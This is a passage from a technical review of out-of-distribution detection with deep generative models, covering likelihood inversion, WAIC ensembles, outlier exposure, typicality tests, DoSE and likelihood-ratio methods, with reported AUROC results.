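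The formula does not cover PixelCNN either, because probabilities for whole-number pixel levels have no curvature to calculate. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) examined the pixel predictions of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The model predicted SVHN's pixels with smaller errors and more confidence than CIFAR-10's, and both raise the likelihood. Pixels can be easy to predict even when their variance is high. For example, an image that is black on the left and white on the right has the largest possible variance around mid-grey, but almost every pixel in it matches its neighbours.

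In VAEs, the effect of contrast can be reversed. Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, scored artificial images of varying contrast with two types of decoder. The first used the continuous Bernoulli distribution, which treats each pixel value as a continuous number between 0 and 1, and gave high-contrast images higher likelihood. Among celebrity faces, it gave the highest likelihood to those that stood out against dark backgrounds. The second gave a separate probability to each of the 256 pixel levels. It reconstructed high-contrast images less accurately and so gave them lower likelihood. Greying an image should therefore raise its likelihood under the second decoder and lower it under the first. The role of variance in a VAE seems to depend on the choice of decoder distribution, which has little to do with the data.

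### A small amount of noise

Greying changes variance and fine detail together. Lu and colleagues separated the two by adding faint random noise to SVHN images, which alters the detail but hardly affects the variance. SVHN's average pixel variance rose from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, and the order of the two datasets within each colour channel stayed the same. The variance formula therefore predicts almost no change in likelihood. But under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood of the noisy SVHN images fell below that of the CIFAR-10 images. Lu and colleagues concluded that differences in variance cannot explain the inversion and that the expansion is too coarse for real data.

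They give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but noise with that variance would have raised SVHN's variance to nearly 0.057. The reported increase instead fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is between one and two grey levels. SVHN would have the lower variance with either figure, so the prediction fails.

The test is strong evidence against the version of the formula that uses only the variance of each pixel. It less clearly refutes the earlier version, which uses the full covariance matrices. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the difference between them varies much less than either value does. A Gaussian fitted to photographs is very narrow in the directions of these differences, so even a small deviation along them lowers the density considerably. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, similarly notes that flows can give OOD data higher likelihood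 when those data lie closer to the peak in low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood.

Noise of one or two grey levels is tiny compared with a pixel's overall standard deviation in SVHN, about 58 levels, but it may be large compared with the usual variation in these narrow directions. A formula that uses the full covariance might therefore predict the reversal that Lu and colleagues observed, though they did not test one. Under such a formula, house numbers would get high likelihood because they are smooth at small scales, which their overall variance barely reflects.

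## Ensembles and training on outliers

Two of the groups that found likelihood inversion in late 2018 also proposed fixes. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) trained several density models on the same images and lowered the score of any image on which the models disagreed. They reported excellent results, but later studies could not reproduce the most important one. Hendrycks and colleagues instead trained a single model to give low likelihood to a large collection of other images. This helped considerably but requires examples of outliers.

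### Scoring images by disagreement

A trained network depends partly on chance, for example on the random starting values of its weights. Training pushes every model in an ensemble to give high likelihood to familiar images, but constrains the models much less on other images. If one model gives an unfamiliar image a high likelihood by accident, a second model with different starting values may not. Disagreement between models may therefore be a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from randomness in the images.

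The score that Choi and colleagues used is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, or WAIC:

WAIC(x) = average over models of log p(x) − variance over models of log p(x).

A low score marks an image as abnormal. Sumio Watanabe introduced the criterion in 2010 to correct for the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. His theory requires models drawn from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data. Choi and colleagues had no such draws, so they used five networks, each trained on the full training set from different starting values.

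For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, they reported these AUROCs:

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood of one model | WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| Scaled-down ImageNet | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, mirrored | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.506 | 0.504 |

On SVHN, WAIC took detection from almost always wrong to perfect, beating ODIN, a detector based on a trained classifier, which scored 0.899. For VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.423 to 0.766.

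The clearest support for the reasoning behind WAIC came from inputs that the researchers had altered to raise a VAE's likelihood. A single model trained on MNIST gave every altered input a higher likelihood than any real digit, for an AUROC of 0, while WAIC scored 1.0. Comparing several networks should reveal an alteration that exploits the quirks of one. But the ensemble hardly helped on credit card fraud, where WAIC scored 0.947 and a single model 0.946.

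### Why WAIC should have failed on SVHN

Choi and colleagues argued that their own method should not have worked. They fitted an ensemble of ten Gaussians to points drawn from a D-dimensional Gaussian, leaving out some of the data each time, and found that WAIC was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance. But nearly all draws from such a Gaussian lie about √D from its centre, so WAIC gives its best score to a highly unusual point. Since flows trained on CIFAR-10 place SVHN images closer to the latent centre than CIFAR-10 images, WAIC should accept the SVHN images too.

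WAIC rejects the centre only if the fitted curves' log-densities vary enough there. Suppose the curves share a centre but have slightly different standard deviations of 1 + δ. At distance r from the centre, a small δ changes the log-density by about δ(r² − D). This change is close to zero at distance √D, but at the centre the variance of the log-density is D² times the variance of δ. The centre's advantage in average log-density is D/2, so the penalty outweighs it only if the standard deviation of δ is more than 1/√(2D), or about 1.3% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Curves fitted to n independent points differ by only about 1/√(2nD), which is always too little. Neural networks could differ by more, because their training also introduces variation unrelated to the amount of data.

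Choi and colleagues then measured how far from the centre of the latent space their Glow models placed images. In theory, the training data should lie about √3072, or 55.4, from the centre. The mean distances for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54. The distances of points drawn from the bell curve itself have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so a mean of 42 is far outside the expected range. Even the training photographs were too close to the centre. Choi and colleagues found this "quite disturbing" and suggested that flows might generate better samples if training put the photographs at the right distance.

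The measurement helps explain why a simpler detector did badly. That detector scored each image by how much its latent point's distance from the origin differed from the expected 55.4, and its AUROC was 0.744 on SVHN, 0.229 on CelebA and 0.123 on ImageNet. Choi and colleagues attributed WAIC's success to the fact that these distances varied more from model to model for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. This describes how WAIC separated the datasets in their experiment, but it does not explain why the models should differ more on images of house numbers.

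### Failed replications

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained five Glow models and could not reproduce the SVHN result. The WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or were higher, so the inversion remained. They found that the two known differences from the original set-up, the optimiser and early stopping, did not affect the outcome.

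Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested WAIC with five PixelCNN++ models. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.221, better than the 0.089 for likelihood alone but much worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it was 0.146, compared with 0.095 for likelihood alone. WAIC made almost no difference for models of bacterial DNA, where it scored 0.628 and likelihood scored 0.626.

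Ren and colleagues used a different kind of model, which could explain their results but not those of *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which Alemi co-wrote and which again used five Glow models. That paper reports a WAIC AUROC of 0.143 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN in its table and 0.06 in its text. The same table shows that WAIC can make detection worse. For models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.990 with likelihood alone to 0.802 with WAIC.

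The pattern also holds for newer models. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained ensembles of five continuous normalizing flows, which turn noise into images by following a learned differential equation. WAIC raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.332 and lowered it for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.980 to 0.745. When they plotted the variance term alone, its values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily. The large drop in AUROC for the models trained on SVHN implies that many familiar house numbers had a higher variance than unfamiliar photographs.

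Some of the conflict between studies may come from the WAIC formula. It subtracts a variance, which has squared units, from an average, which does not, so their relative weight depends on the unit of log-likelihood. In the 2018 experiments with a single Glow model, house numbers had an advantage of about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats. A variance of 2,290 would offset that advantage, and it corresponds to a standard deviation of only 48 nats, less than 1% of a typical house number's log-likelihood. Small differences in how much the models vary could therefore decide whether WAIC works. In bits per dimension, the same variation between models would give a variance of about 0.0005, which is negligible compared with the house numbers' advantage of 1.075.

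However, an ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members differ, so no choice of unit helps if the models all make the same mistake. Likelihood inversion is mostly a shared error, since averaging five flows left it almost unchanged. The perfect score on SVHN probably depended on some detail of the original models or their training, but none of these studies identified it.

### Where ensembles are still useful

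Ensembles of classifiers have done better at OOD detection. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, five classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.937 against SVHN, although a single classifier already scored 0.910. *probly* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods on ImageNet classifiers, also reports that an ensemble clearly outperformed a single model.

Even there, the link between disagreement and unfamiliarity is indirect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model sees more training data. With enough data, a perfect measure of it would be low for every input, including unfamiliar ones. The argument is about classifiers, but it applies equally to the reasoning behind WAIC, because adding more training photographs would not make a house number any more similar to them.

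Some newer systems use ensembles to predict what happens next. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after each action. Several networks predict the next state in the model's internal representation, and the safety filter treats strong disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. The method compares the networks' whole predicted distributions instead of using the plain variance of the predictions, which mixes lack of knowledge with randomness in the situation itself.

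### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues called their method outlier exposure. It adds a second objective to a model's training, based on an auxiliary dataset of outliers. For a density model, each step compares a familiar image with an outlier:

loss = max(0, m + NLL(familiar image) − NLL(outlier)).

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, and the margin m equals the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the outlier's NLL is higher than the familiar image's by at least one unit per pixel. Until then, training can reduce the loss by making the familiar image more probable or the outlier less probable. Without the cut-off at zero, training could keep lowering the loss forever by making outliers less probable.

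The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then continued training a PixelCNN++ model of CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data. The AUROC rose or stayed the same on every test set:

| Unfamiliar images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 |
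| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.764 | 0.909 |
| Artificial blobs | 0.932 | 0.995 |
| Two-level noise | 0.442 | 0.565 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.658 | 0.837 |

The inversion on SVHN disappeared, with house numbers now usually scoring as more abnormal than photographs, but the model was still a poor filter. A threshold that caught 95% of house numbers would also have rejected 86.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, down from 98.8% before. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier did better without any outlier training, with an AUROC of 0.918 on SVHN, and outlier exposure raised its AUROC to 0.984. On this evidence, someone who already has a suitable set of outliers has little reason to prefer the density model.

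Outlier exposure worked better for language models, which are autoregressive density models of text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained them on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and used Wikipedia articles as outliers. The added objective pushed the models towards giving equal probability to every possible next token in the Wikipedia text. The average AUROC for detecting emails, reviews, weblogs and other web text rose from 0.812 to 0.992 for a model that predicts words and from 0.775 to 0.863 for one that predicts characters.

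### Knowing the anomalies in advance

Part of the appeal of Bishop's threshold was that it needed no examples of anomalies, so a system could reject things its designers had never imagined. Choi and colleagues objected to training detectors on known anomalies for this reason, calling it a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, as with medical seizures, or when an adversary can invent new ones. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* adds that a model trained on one set of outliers may overfit to it and then make confident mistakes on another.

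Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection by keeping the test outliers separate from the training outliers. Their best evidence comes from classifiers. One, trained on SVHN with natural images as its outliers, became better at detecting emojis and photographed letters, which look nothing like natural images. Its AUROC for emojis and other icons rose from 0.964 to 0.998. The improvement of PixelCNN++ on SVHN is also evidence, if few of the web pictures resembled house numbers.

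But the transfer depended on the choice of outliers. When the researchers made outliers by adding noise to training images, a classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier got better at detection as the researchers increased the number of CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers from 10 to 30, but barely improved after 50. Cutting the web collection to 50,000 pictures made almost no difference.

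Outliers close to the training data remained difficult. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, tested on 69 other kinds, the AUROC rose only from 0.615 to 0.631. So the reply holds for outliers that differ broadly from the training data, if the auxiliary set is varied enough, but it is much weaker for outliers close to that data. Experiments with fixed test sets cannot resolve the concern about an adversary.

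One method tested in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) uses auxiliary data without retraining the original model. It trains a second density model on a broader image collection and subtracts that model's log-likelihood from the original's, so the extra images serve as a baseline.

*Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) combines disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers with several other warning signals. It uses synthetic outliers to determine whether a high or a low value of each signal indicates an anomaly, and how much weight to give the signal. The choice of synthetic outliers would matter a lot if one of the signals were the likelihood from an image model. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns very low likelihood to random noise but very high likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN, so using noise as the synthetic outliers would teach the method to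 treat low likelihood as the sign of an anomaly, which fails on SVHN.

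## Typical sets and the typicality test

A threshold on likelihood rejects only inputs that score too low. Images of house numbers score too high under a model of photographs, so an obvious fix is to reject unusually high scores as well. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test based on the typical set, the inputs whose log-likelihood is close to the average for the model's own samples. The test works well on batches of images from one source. It is much weaker on single images, and it fails when unfamiliar images have the same average likelihood as familiar ones.

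### High density, little volume

The typical set comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 work on information. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵². Any one sequence with 100 tails has a probability of only about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹, but there are about 2⁴⁶⁴ such sequences and only one without tails. Almost every run of 1,000 tosses therefore contains roughly 100 tails, and a run of all heads never occurs in practice.

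Formally, a sequence of N draws from a distribution p with entropy H is typical if

| −(1/N) · log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H | ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. If the draws are independent, the average on the left converges to H as N grows, so the typical set ends up with almost all of the probability. The coin has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, while the sequence of all heads scores 0.152 bits per toss. However long it is, that sequence is not typical for any tolerance below 0.317.

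An image is a single draw, but it consists of thousands of values, which can play the role of the sequence. Take a bell curve over D independent values, each with standard deviation 1. For one draw at distance r from the centre, the condition becomes

½ · | D − r² | ≤ ε.

The typical set is then a thin shell of radius √D, also called the Gaussian annulus. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives a radius of 55.4, the radius Choi and colleagues expected for Glow's training data.

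The log-density is D/2, or 1,536 nats, higher at the centre than on the shell, a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁷. Draws still rarely land near the centre because there is so little volume there. At half the radius, the log-density is 1,152 nats higher than on the shell. But the volume of a thin shell grows as r³⁰⁷¹, so halving the radius lowers the log-volume by 2,129 nats. A draw is therefore about e⁹⁷⁷ times less likely to land at that distance than on the shell. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a bell curve centred on a uniform grey image, which has the highest density of any image even though no sample looks like it.

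They conjectured that deep density models behave the same way. Images of house numbers would correspond to points near the centre, where the density is high but the volume is so small that the model almost never generates such images. This matches the earlier counting estimate for Glow.

### From bell curves to photographs

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, built an artificial case in which the conjecture should hold. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true source of the data. To make outliers, they set half of the VAE's hidden values to zero, the centre of their distribution, which should give the resulting images a higher density than ordinary samples. A PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 ordinary samples from the VAE did assign the outliers higher likelihood. Likelihood inversion can therefore be correct,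 although this experiment does not establish that it is correct for images of real house numbers.

They also fitted a multivariate Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, lower than that of any deep model in the same comparison, so the inversion does not require deep learning. For a Gaussian, the variance explanation's second-order formula for the likelihood gap is exact apart from the effect of different means, so the version with full covariance matrices probably gives the correct direction here.

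The weak point of the argument is the assumption that photographs lie in a thin shell. The bell curve has such a shell because its log-density is a sum of thousands of independent terms, whose random variations largely cancel, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Wang and colleagues knew of comparable guarantees only for log-concave distributions and for stationary ergodic processes, roughly sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout, and photographs fit neither description well. The likelihoods of familiar photographs also vary a lot. When Bomatter and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images with a flow trained on CIFAR-10, both the highest and the lowest likelihoods belonged to CIFAR-10 images.

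Researchers also dispute whether the typical set is the right set to use, because adding the centre to the shell would give another set with practically the same probability.

### The algorithm

The test takes a batch of M images and decides whether the whole batch is unfamiliar. Nalisnick and colleagues used these steps:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images, as an estimate Ĥ of the entropy.
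2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from familiar images that the model did not see in training. For each batch, compute the distance between its mean negative log-likelihood and Ĥ.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. For a new batch, compute the same distance and reject the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

This repeated resampling, called the bootstrap, shows how far the average of a familiar batch strays by chance, without assuming a shape for the likelihood distribution. The first three steps happen before the system goes into use, so checking a batch takes little more computation than calculating its likelihoods.

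Step 1 departs from the theory by using training images. A model's typical set depends on the model's own entropy, which one would normally estimate from the model's samples. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this and found that it usually worked less well. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the test detected none of the NotMNIST batches of 25 when it used samples, and all of them when it used training images. They attributed this to the samples' likelihoods being more spread out.

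The average in step 1 equals the entropy of the training data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. The test therefore checks whether a batch's average log-likelihood is close to that of the training images, which amounts to checking for the model's typical set only if the model fits well. The test's successes are weaker evidence for the typical-set explanation than they seem, because anything that shifts the likelihoods of unfamiliar images up or down would produce them.

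### Results on batches

The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test rejected.

| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
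| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 |

The false-alarm rate was about 1% for the model trained on CIFAR-10 and at most 5% for the others. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair on which a one-sided threshold failed, ten images were enough for perfect detection. Averaging ten images narrows the spread of the batch averages by a factor of about 3.2 but leaves the gap between the two datasets' averages unchanged.

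The bootstrap contributed little to this. An ordinary t-test, which compares the batch's mean log-likelihood with that of the training set, caught 44% of the SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten. Looking for differences in both directions and averaging over several images mattered more.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tested how far each image's latent point lay from the shell of radius 55.4. This test caught only 19% of SVHN batches of ten, compared with 100% for the likelihood version. Glow puts even its training images at the wrong radius, as Choi and colleagues had found, and the latent distance leaves out the volume term.

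The test assumes that all the images in a batch come from the same source, which limits its use as a safety filter. A deployed classifier may receive one strange image among many ordinary ones. In a batch of ten, that image would shift the average only a tenth as much as ten such images would.

### When the averages coincide

The test failed completely for PixelCNN on NotMNIST. It rejected 1% of the batches of letters at every batch size, fewer than the 3% to 5% of clothing batches that it rejected by mistake. The log-likelihood histograms for letters and clothing overlapped almost perfectly, so larger batches could not help.

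Glow had the same problem when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on CelebA and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All the histograms peaked at nearly the same value, and the unfamiliar images were on average even closer to the entropy estimate than the test faces were. Any threshold that rejected the unfamiliar images would have rejected the faces too.

Such coincidences are possible because the average score of unfamiliar images is also their entropy plus a KL divergence. Simple images that the model fits badly can therefore have the same average as more varied images that it fits well. The test cannot detect such a dataset, even with an unlimited number of images.

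These failures depend on the model as well as the data. PixelCNN and the VAE showed less overlap than Glow between CelebA and the two CIFAR datasets. With the VAE, the typicality test detected 99% of the NotMNIST batches of two that it missed with PixelCNN. Sometimes the same model contains the information that the typicality test misses. A kernel test that compared the gradients of PixelCNN's log-likelihood, instead of its values, detected every NotMNIST batch of ten. But it detected only 27% of the MNIST batches of ten, while the typicality test detected all of them.

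The test also performs poorly on related datasets. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it detected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. This is probably because images in the two datasets have similar low-level statistics and therefore similar likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues instead found the result unsurprising because they described CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100. Both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, but they have different classes.

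### Testing one image

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes a short proof that helps explain why the test needs batches. Let p be the distribution of the data, q the model and s the number of images in a familiar batch. The batch's mean negative log-likelihood exceeds the entropy of p by the KL divergence on average, and its variance is Var(log q)/s, where Var(log q) is the variance for single familiar images. Markov's inequality then gives

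P(distance from the entropy ≥ ε) ≤ [KL² + Var(log q)/s] / ε².

The tolerance ε must be large compared with both terms for the test to accept nearly all familiar batches. The variance term is small for a large batch, but the full variance remains for a single image. Maximum likelihood does not directly reduce this variance, because it minimises only the KL divergence. A tolerance wide enough for the variety of ordinary photographs will also accept many unfamiliar images.

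With a batch size of one, the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.870 for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, compared with 0.064 for likelihood. But rejecting high scores makes detection worse when unfamiliar images score low. Against CelebA, the same model's AUROC fell from 0.914 with likelihood to 0.848 with typicality.

Bomatter and colleagues got a worse result with a continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10. The typicality test scored 0.421 against CelebA, which is worse than guessing and below the 0.496 of plain likelihood. The faces' log-likelihoods clustered more tightly than those of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so faces tended to score as more typical than the photographs. The images the test ranked as most abnormal were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

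### Patterns in the prediction errors

Log-likelihood is a single number, so very different images can share it. Wang and colleagues give an example that the shell test cannot detect. They choose a random point on a circle of radius √2 and repeat its two coordinates to fill a vector of D values. The squares of the values average exactly 1, so the vector lies exactly √D from the centre. But it has an obvious repeating pattern that independent draws from a bell curve would almost never produce.

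Their own test looks for such patterns in the errors of an autoregressive model. These errors, or residuals, are the pixel values minus the model's predicted means. If the image comes from the distribution the model has learned, the residuals should be white noise, meaning they are uncorrelated. On an unfamiliar image, the model misses some of the structure, which remains in the residuals. When the researchers plotted the residuals of face images under a model trained on CIFAR-10, the faces were clearly visible.

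The Box–Pierce statistic, which comes from the study of time series, measures the correlation that is left:

Q = D · (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²).

Here ρ_l is the correlation between residuals l places apart in the sequence, and a large Q marks the image as unfamiliar. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, Wang and colleagues kept only the distances that are multiples of 96, which link pixels in the same column, because the other correlations mostly added noise.

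With a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the white-noise test scored 0.83 against SVHN and 0.97 against CelebA, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for a two-sided likelihood test. The white-noise test works on single images and needs accurate average predictions, but not an accurate density. However, it relies on unfamiliar images leaving correlated errors, which they don't always do. For an autoregressive model trained on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, it scored only 0.62 against SVHN, while the two-sided likelihood test scored 0.93.

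The same test worked with the plain Gaussian in place of the neural network, scoring 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A Gaussian can represent only linear relations between pixels, so these datasets must differ greatly in low-level statistics. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to semantic content.

To check this, Wang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against a part of CIFAR-100 that excluded overlapping kinds of animals and vehicles. The white-noise test fell to 0.58 with PixelCNN++ and 0.60 with the Gaussian. It reached 0.84 when they applied it to the reconstruction errors of a VAE, but it had no consistent advantage on three other sets of computer-generated images. In a wider comparison in the appendix of *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, no test was best against every kind of outlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers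 may have to choose a test for each problem based on what they know about the likely outliers.

### Density of states estimation

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends typicality from log-likelihood to several statistics at once. Its method, DoSE, is named after the density of states in physics, which counts how many configurations of a system have a given energy. DoSE computes each statistic for every training image and fits a smooth curve to each statistic's histogram. It scores a new image by adding the logarithms of the curves' heights at that image's values, and it marks images with low scores as abnormal. Another version replaces the separate curves with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data and can account for correlations between the statistics.

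For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, the latent term and the volume term. These two terms explain the failure on CelebA and CIFAR-10. In a plot of one term against the other, points with the same log-likelihood lie on a diagonal line. The two datasets occupy different places in this plot but fall on the same diagonals, so their log-likelihoods coincide even though their latent and volume terms differ.

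Glow trained on CelebA scored 0.634 against CIFAR-10 with the single-image typicality test. DoSE raised this to 0.861 with separate curves and to 0.949 with the support vector machine. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the two versions scored 0.973 and 0.955. DoSE needs no outliers and no extra training of the density model, but it depends on at least one of the statistics differing between familiar and unfamiliar images. No statistic differed clearly when Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 or on mirrored CIFAR-10 images, and the better version of DoSE scored 0.571 and 0.507 on these tests.

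Uninformative statistics do little harm. In an experiment with FashionMNIST and MNIST, adding 10,000 random statistics lowered the AUROC by only about 1%. Adding about 80 statistics that made every unfamiliar image look perfectly typical lowered it by the same amount.

Bomatter and colleagues tested DoSE on continuous flows, together with a new method that examines the latent code itself. A flow should turn a familiar image into 3,072 values that look like independent draws from one bell curve. Their method checks whether the values have the right distribution and whether their frequency spectrum shows repeating patterns. It then scores the image by whichever check gives the more extreme result. The AUROCs for single images were:

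| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Latent-code test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

DoSE lost its advantage on CelebA against CIFAR-10 in these flows, where it did no better than plain likelihood. Splitting the likelihood into its two terms may therefore help with Glow in particular. The latent-code test did much better on this pair, but it relies on the flow turning familiar images into proper noise. Photographs with large plain backgrounds left visible outlines in the latent code, so the test wrongly flagged some CIFAR-10 images.

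Other recent methods replace the likelihood with a ratio based on the slope and curvature of the log-density. This ratio is close to 1 on the typical shell of a standard Gaussian. *SCOPED* (2025) uses it with diffusion models, and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to features from pretrained networks. For non-Gaussian data, researchers have to find the ratio's expected value by experiment.

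### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit is a density model that starts from simple distributions over single variables and combines them by multiplication and weighted averaging. Each node in the circuit is itself a distribution over some of the variables, and the last node covers all of them. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the likelihoods at many of these nodes instead of only the last one. They average each node's likelihood over a batch and measure how far the resulting list of averages is from the one the circuit predicts for its own samples.

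The structure of the circuit makes it possible to calculate that expected average exactly, along with the covariance matrix Σ of the node likelihoods. For a batch of T inputs, the threshold is approximately

√[ Tr(Σ)/T + (z/T) · √(2 Tr(Σ²)) ],

where z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Unlike the typicality test, the method needs no familiar data to set its threshold. The individual nodes can also show where a change occurred. When the circuit had learned the digit 0 and received 8s, the nodes with the largest differences covered the middle of the image, where an 8 has strokes and a 0 does not.

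Bhumika K and colleagues compared the new method with the typicality test on five collections of tabular data, treating one class as familiar and the others as unfamiliar. With batches of 100, the new method detected 98.7% of unfamiliar batches and the typicality test detected 60.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the typicality test had to use samples from the circuit as its reference, and Nalisnick and colleagues had found that samples usually work less well than real data. The new method's results for small batches are uncertain. For batches of ten, the main comparison gives a detection rate of 71.6%, but a comparison of node types gives 36.9% for what appears to be the same version of the method, close to the 35.2% for the typicality test.

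On single inputs from the tabular data, the method did about as well as chance, with a detection rate of 4.0%, close to its false-alarm rate. On MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, its detection rate was 41.9%, compared with 62.4% for the typicality test.

The threshold is exact only for data that follow the circuit's distribution, and real data never quite do. Larger batches make small errors in the model easier to detect, so the test increasingly rejects familiar data. With batches of 1,000, its false-alarm rate on real tabular data was 17.8% instead of the intended 5%, compared with 75.3% for the typicality test. On full-size MNIST digits, which are harder to model, the new method's rate rose to 82.3%. The method also works only with discrete data so far, because its guarantees require node likelihoods between 0 and 1, and densities can exceed 1.

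## Background statistics and likelihood ratios

Ren and colleagues tried to correct the likelihood itself, which the typicality test leaves unchanged, by removing the part that has little to do with an input's semantic content. They argued that most of the likelihood comes from background, such as the empty area around a digit, which familiar and unfamiliar inputs can share. Their method trains a second model to capture the background and subtracts its log-likelihood from the first model's. This worked very well on the standard image pairs and moderately well on bacterial DNA. Other researchers soon built likelihood ratios from different pairs of models, but each ratio depends on a guess about what the anomalies look like.

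### Empty pixels and DNA bases

Images in FashionMNIST and MNIST show a light object on a black background, and black pixels have the value zero. Ren and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST and found a correlation of 0.85 between the proportion of zeros in an image and its log-likelihood. The images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals in FashionMNIST and 1s in MNIST, both of which leave much of the image black.

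An autoregressive model gives each pixel its own log-probability, and mapping these values showed that the highest were in the empty areas of the image. A black pixel surrounded by other black pixels is easy to predict, so it barely lowers the image's total log-likelihood. Digits have thin strokes and usually leave more of the image empty than coats or shirts do, which helps explain why they receive higher likelihoods.

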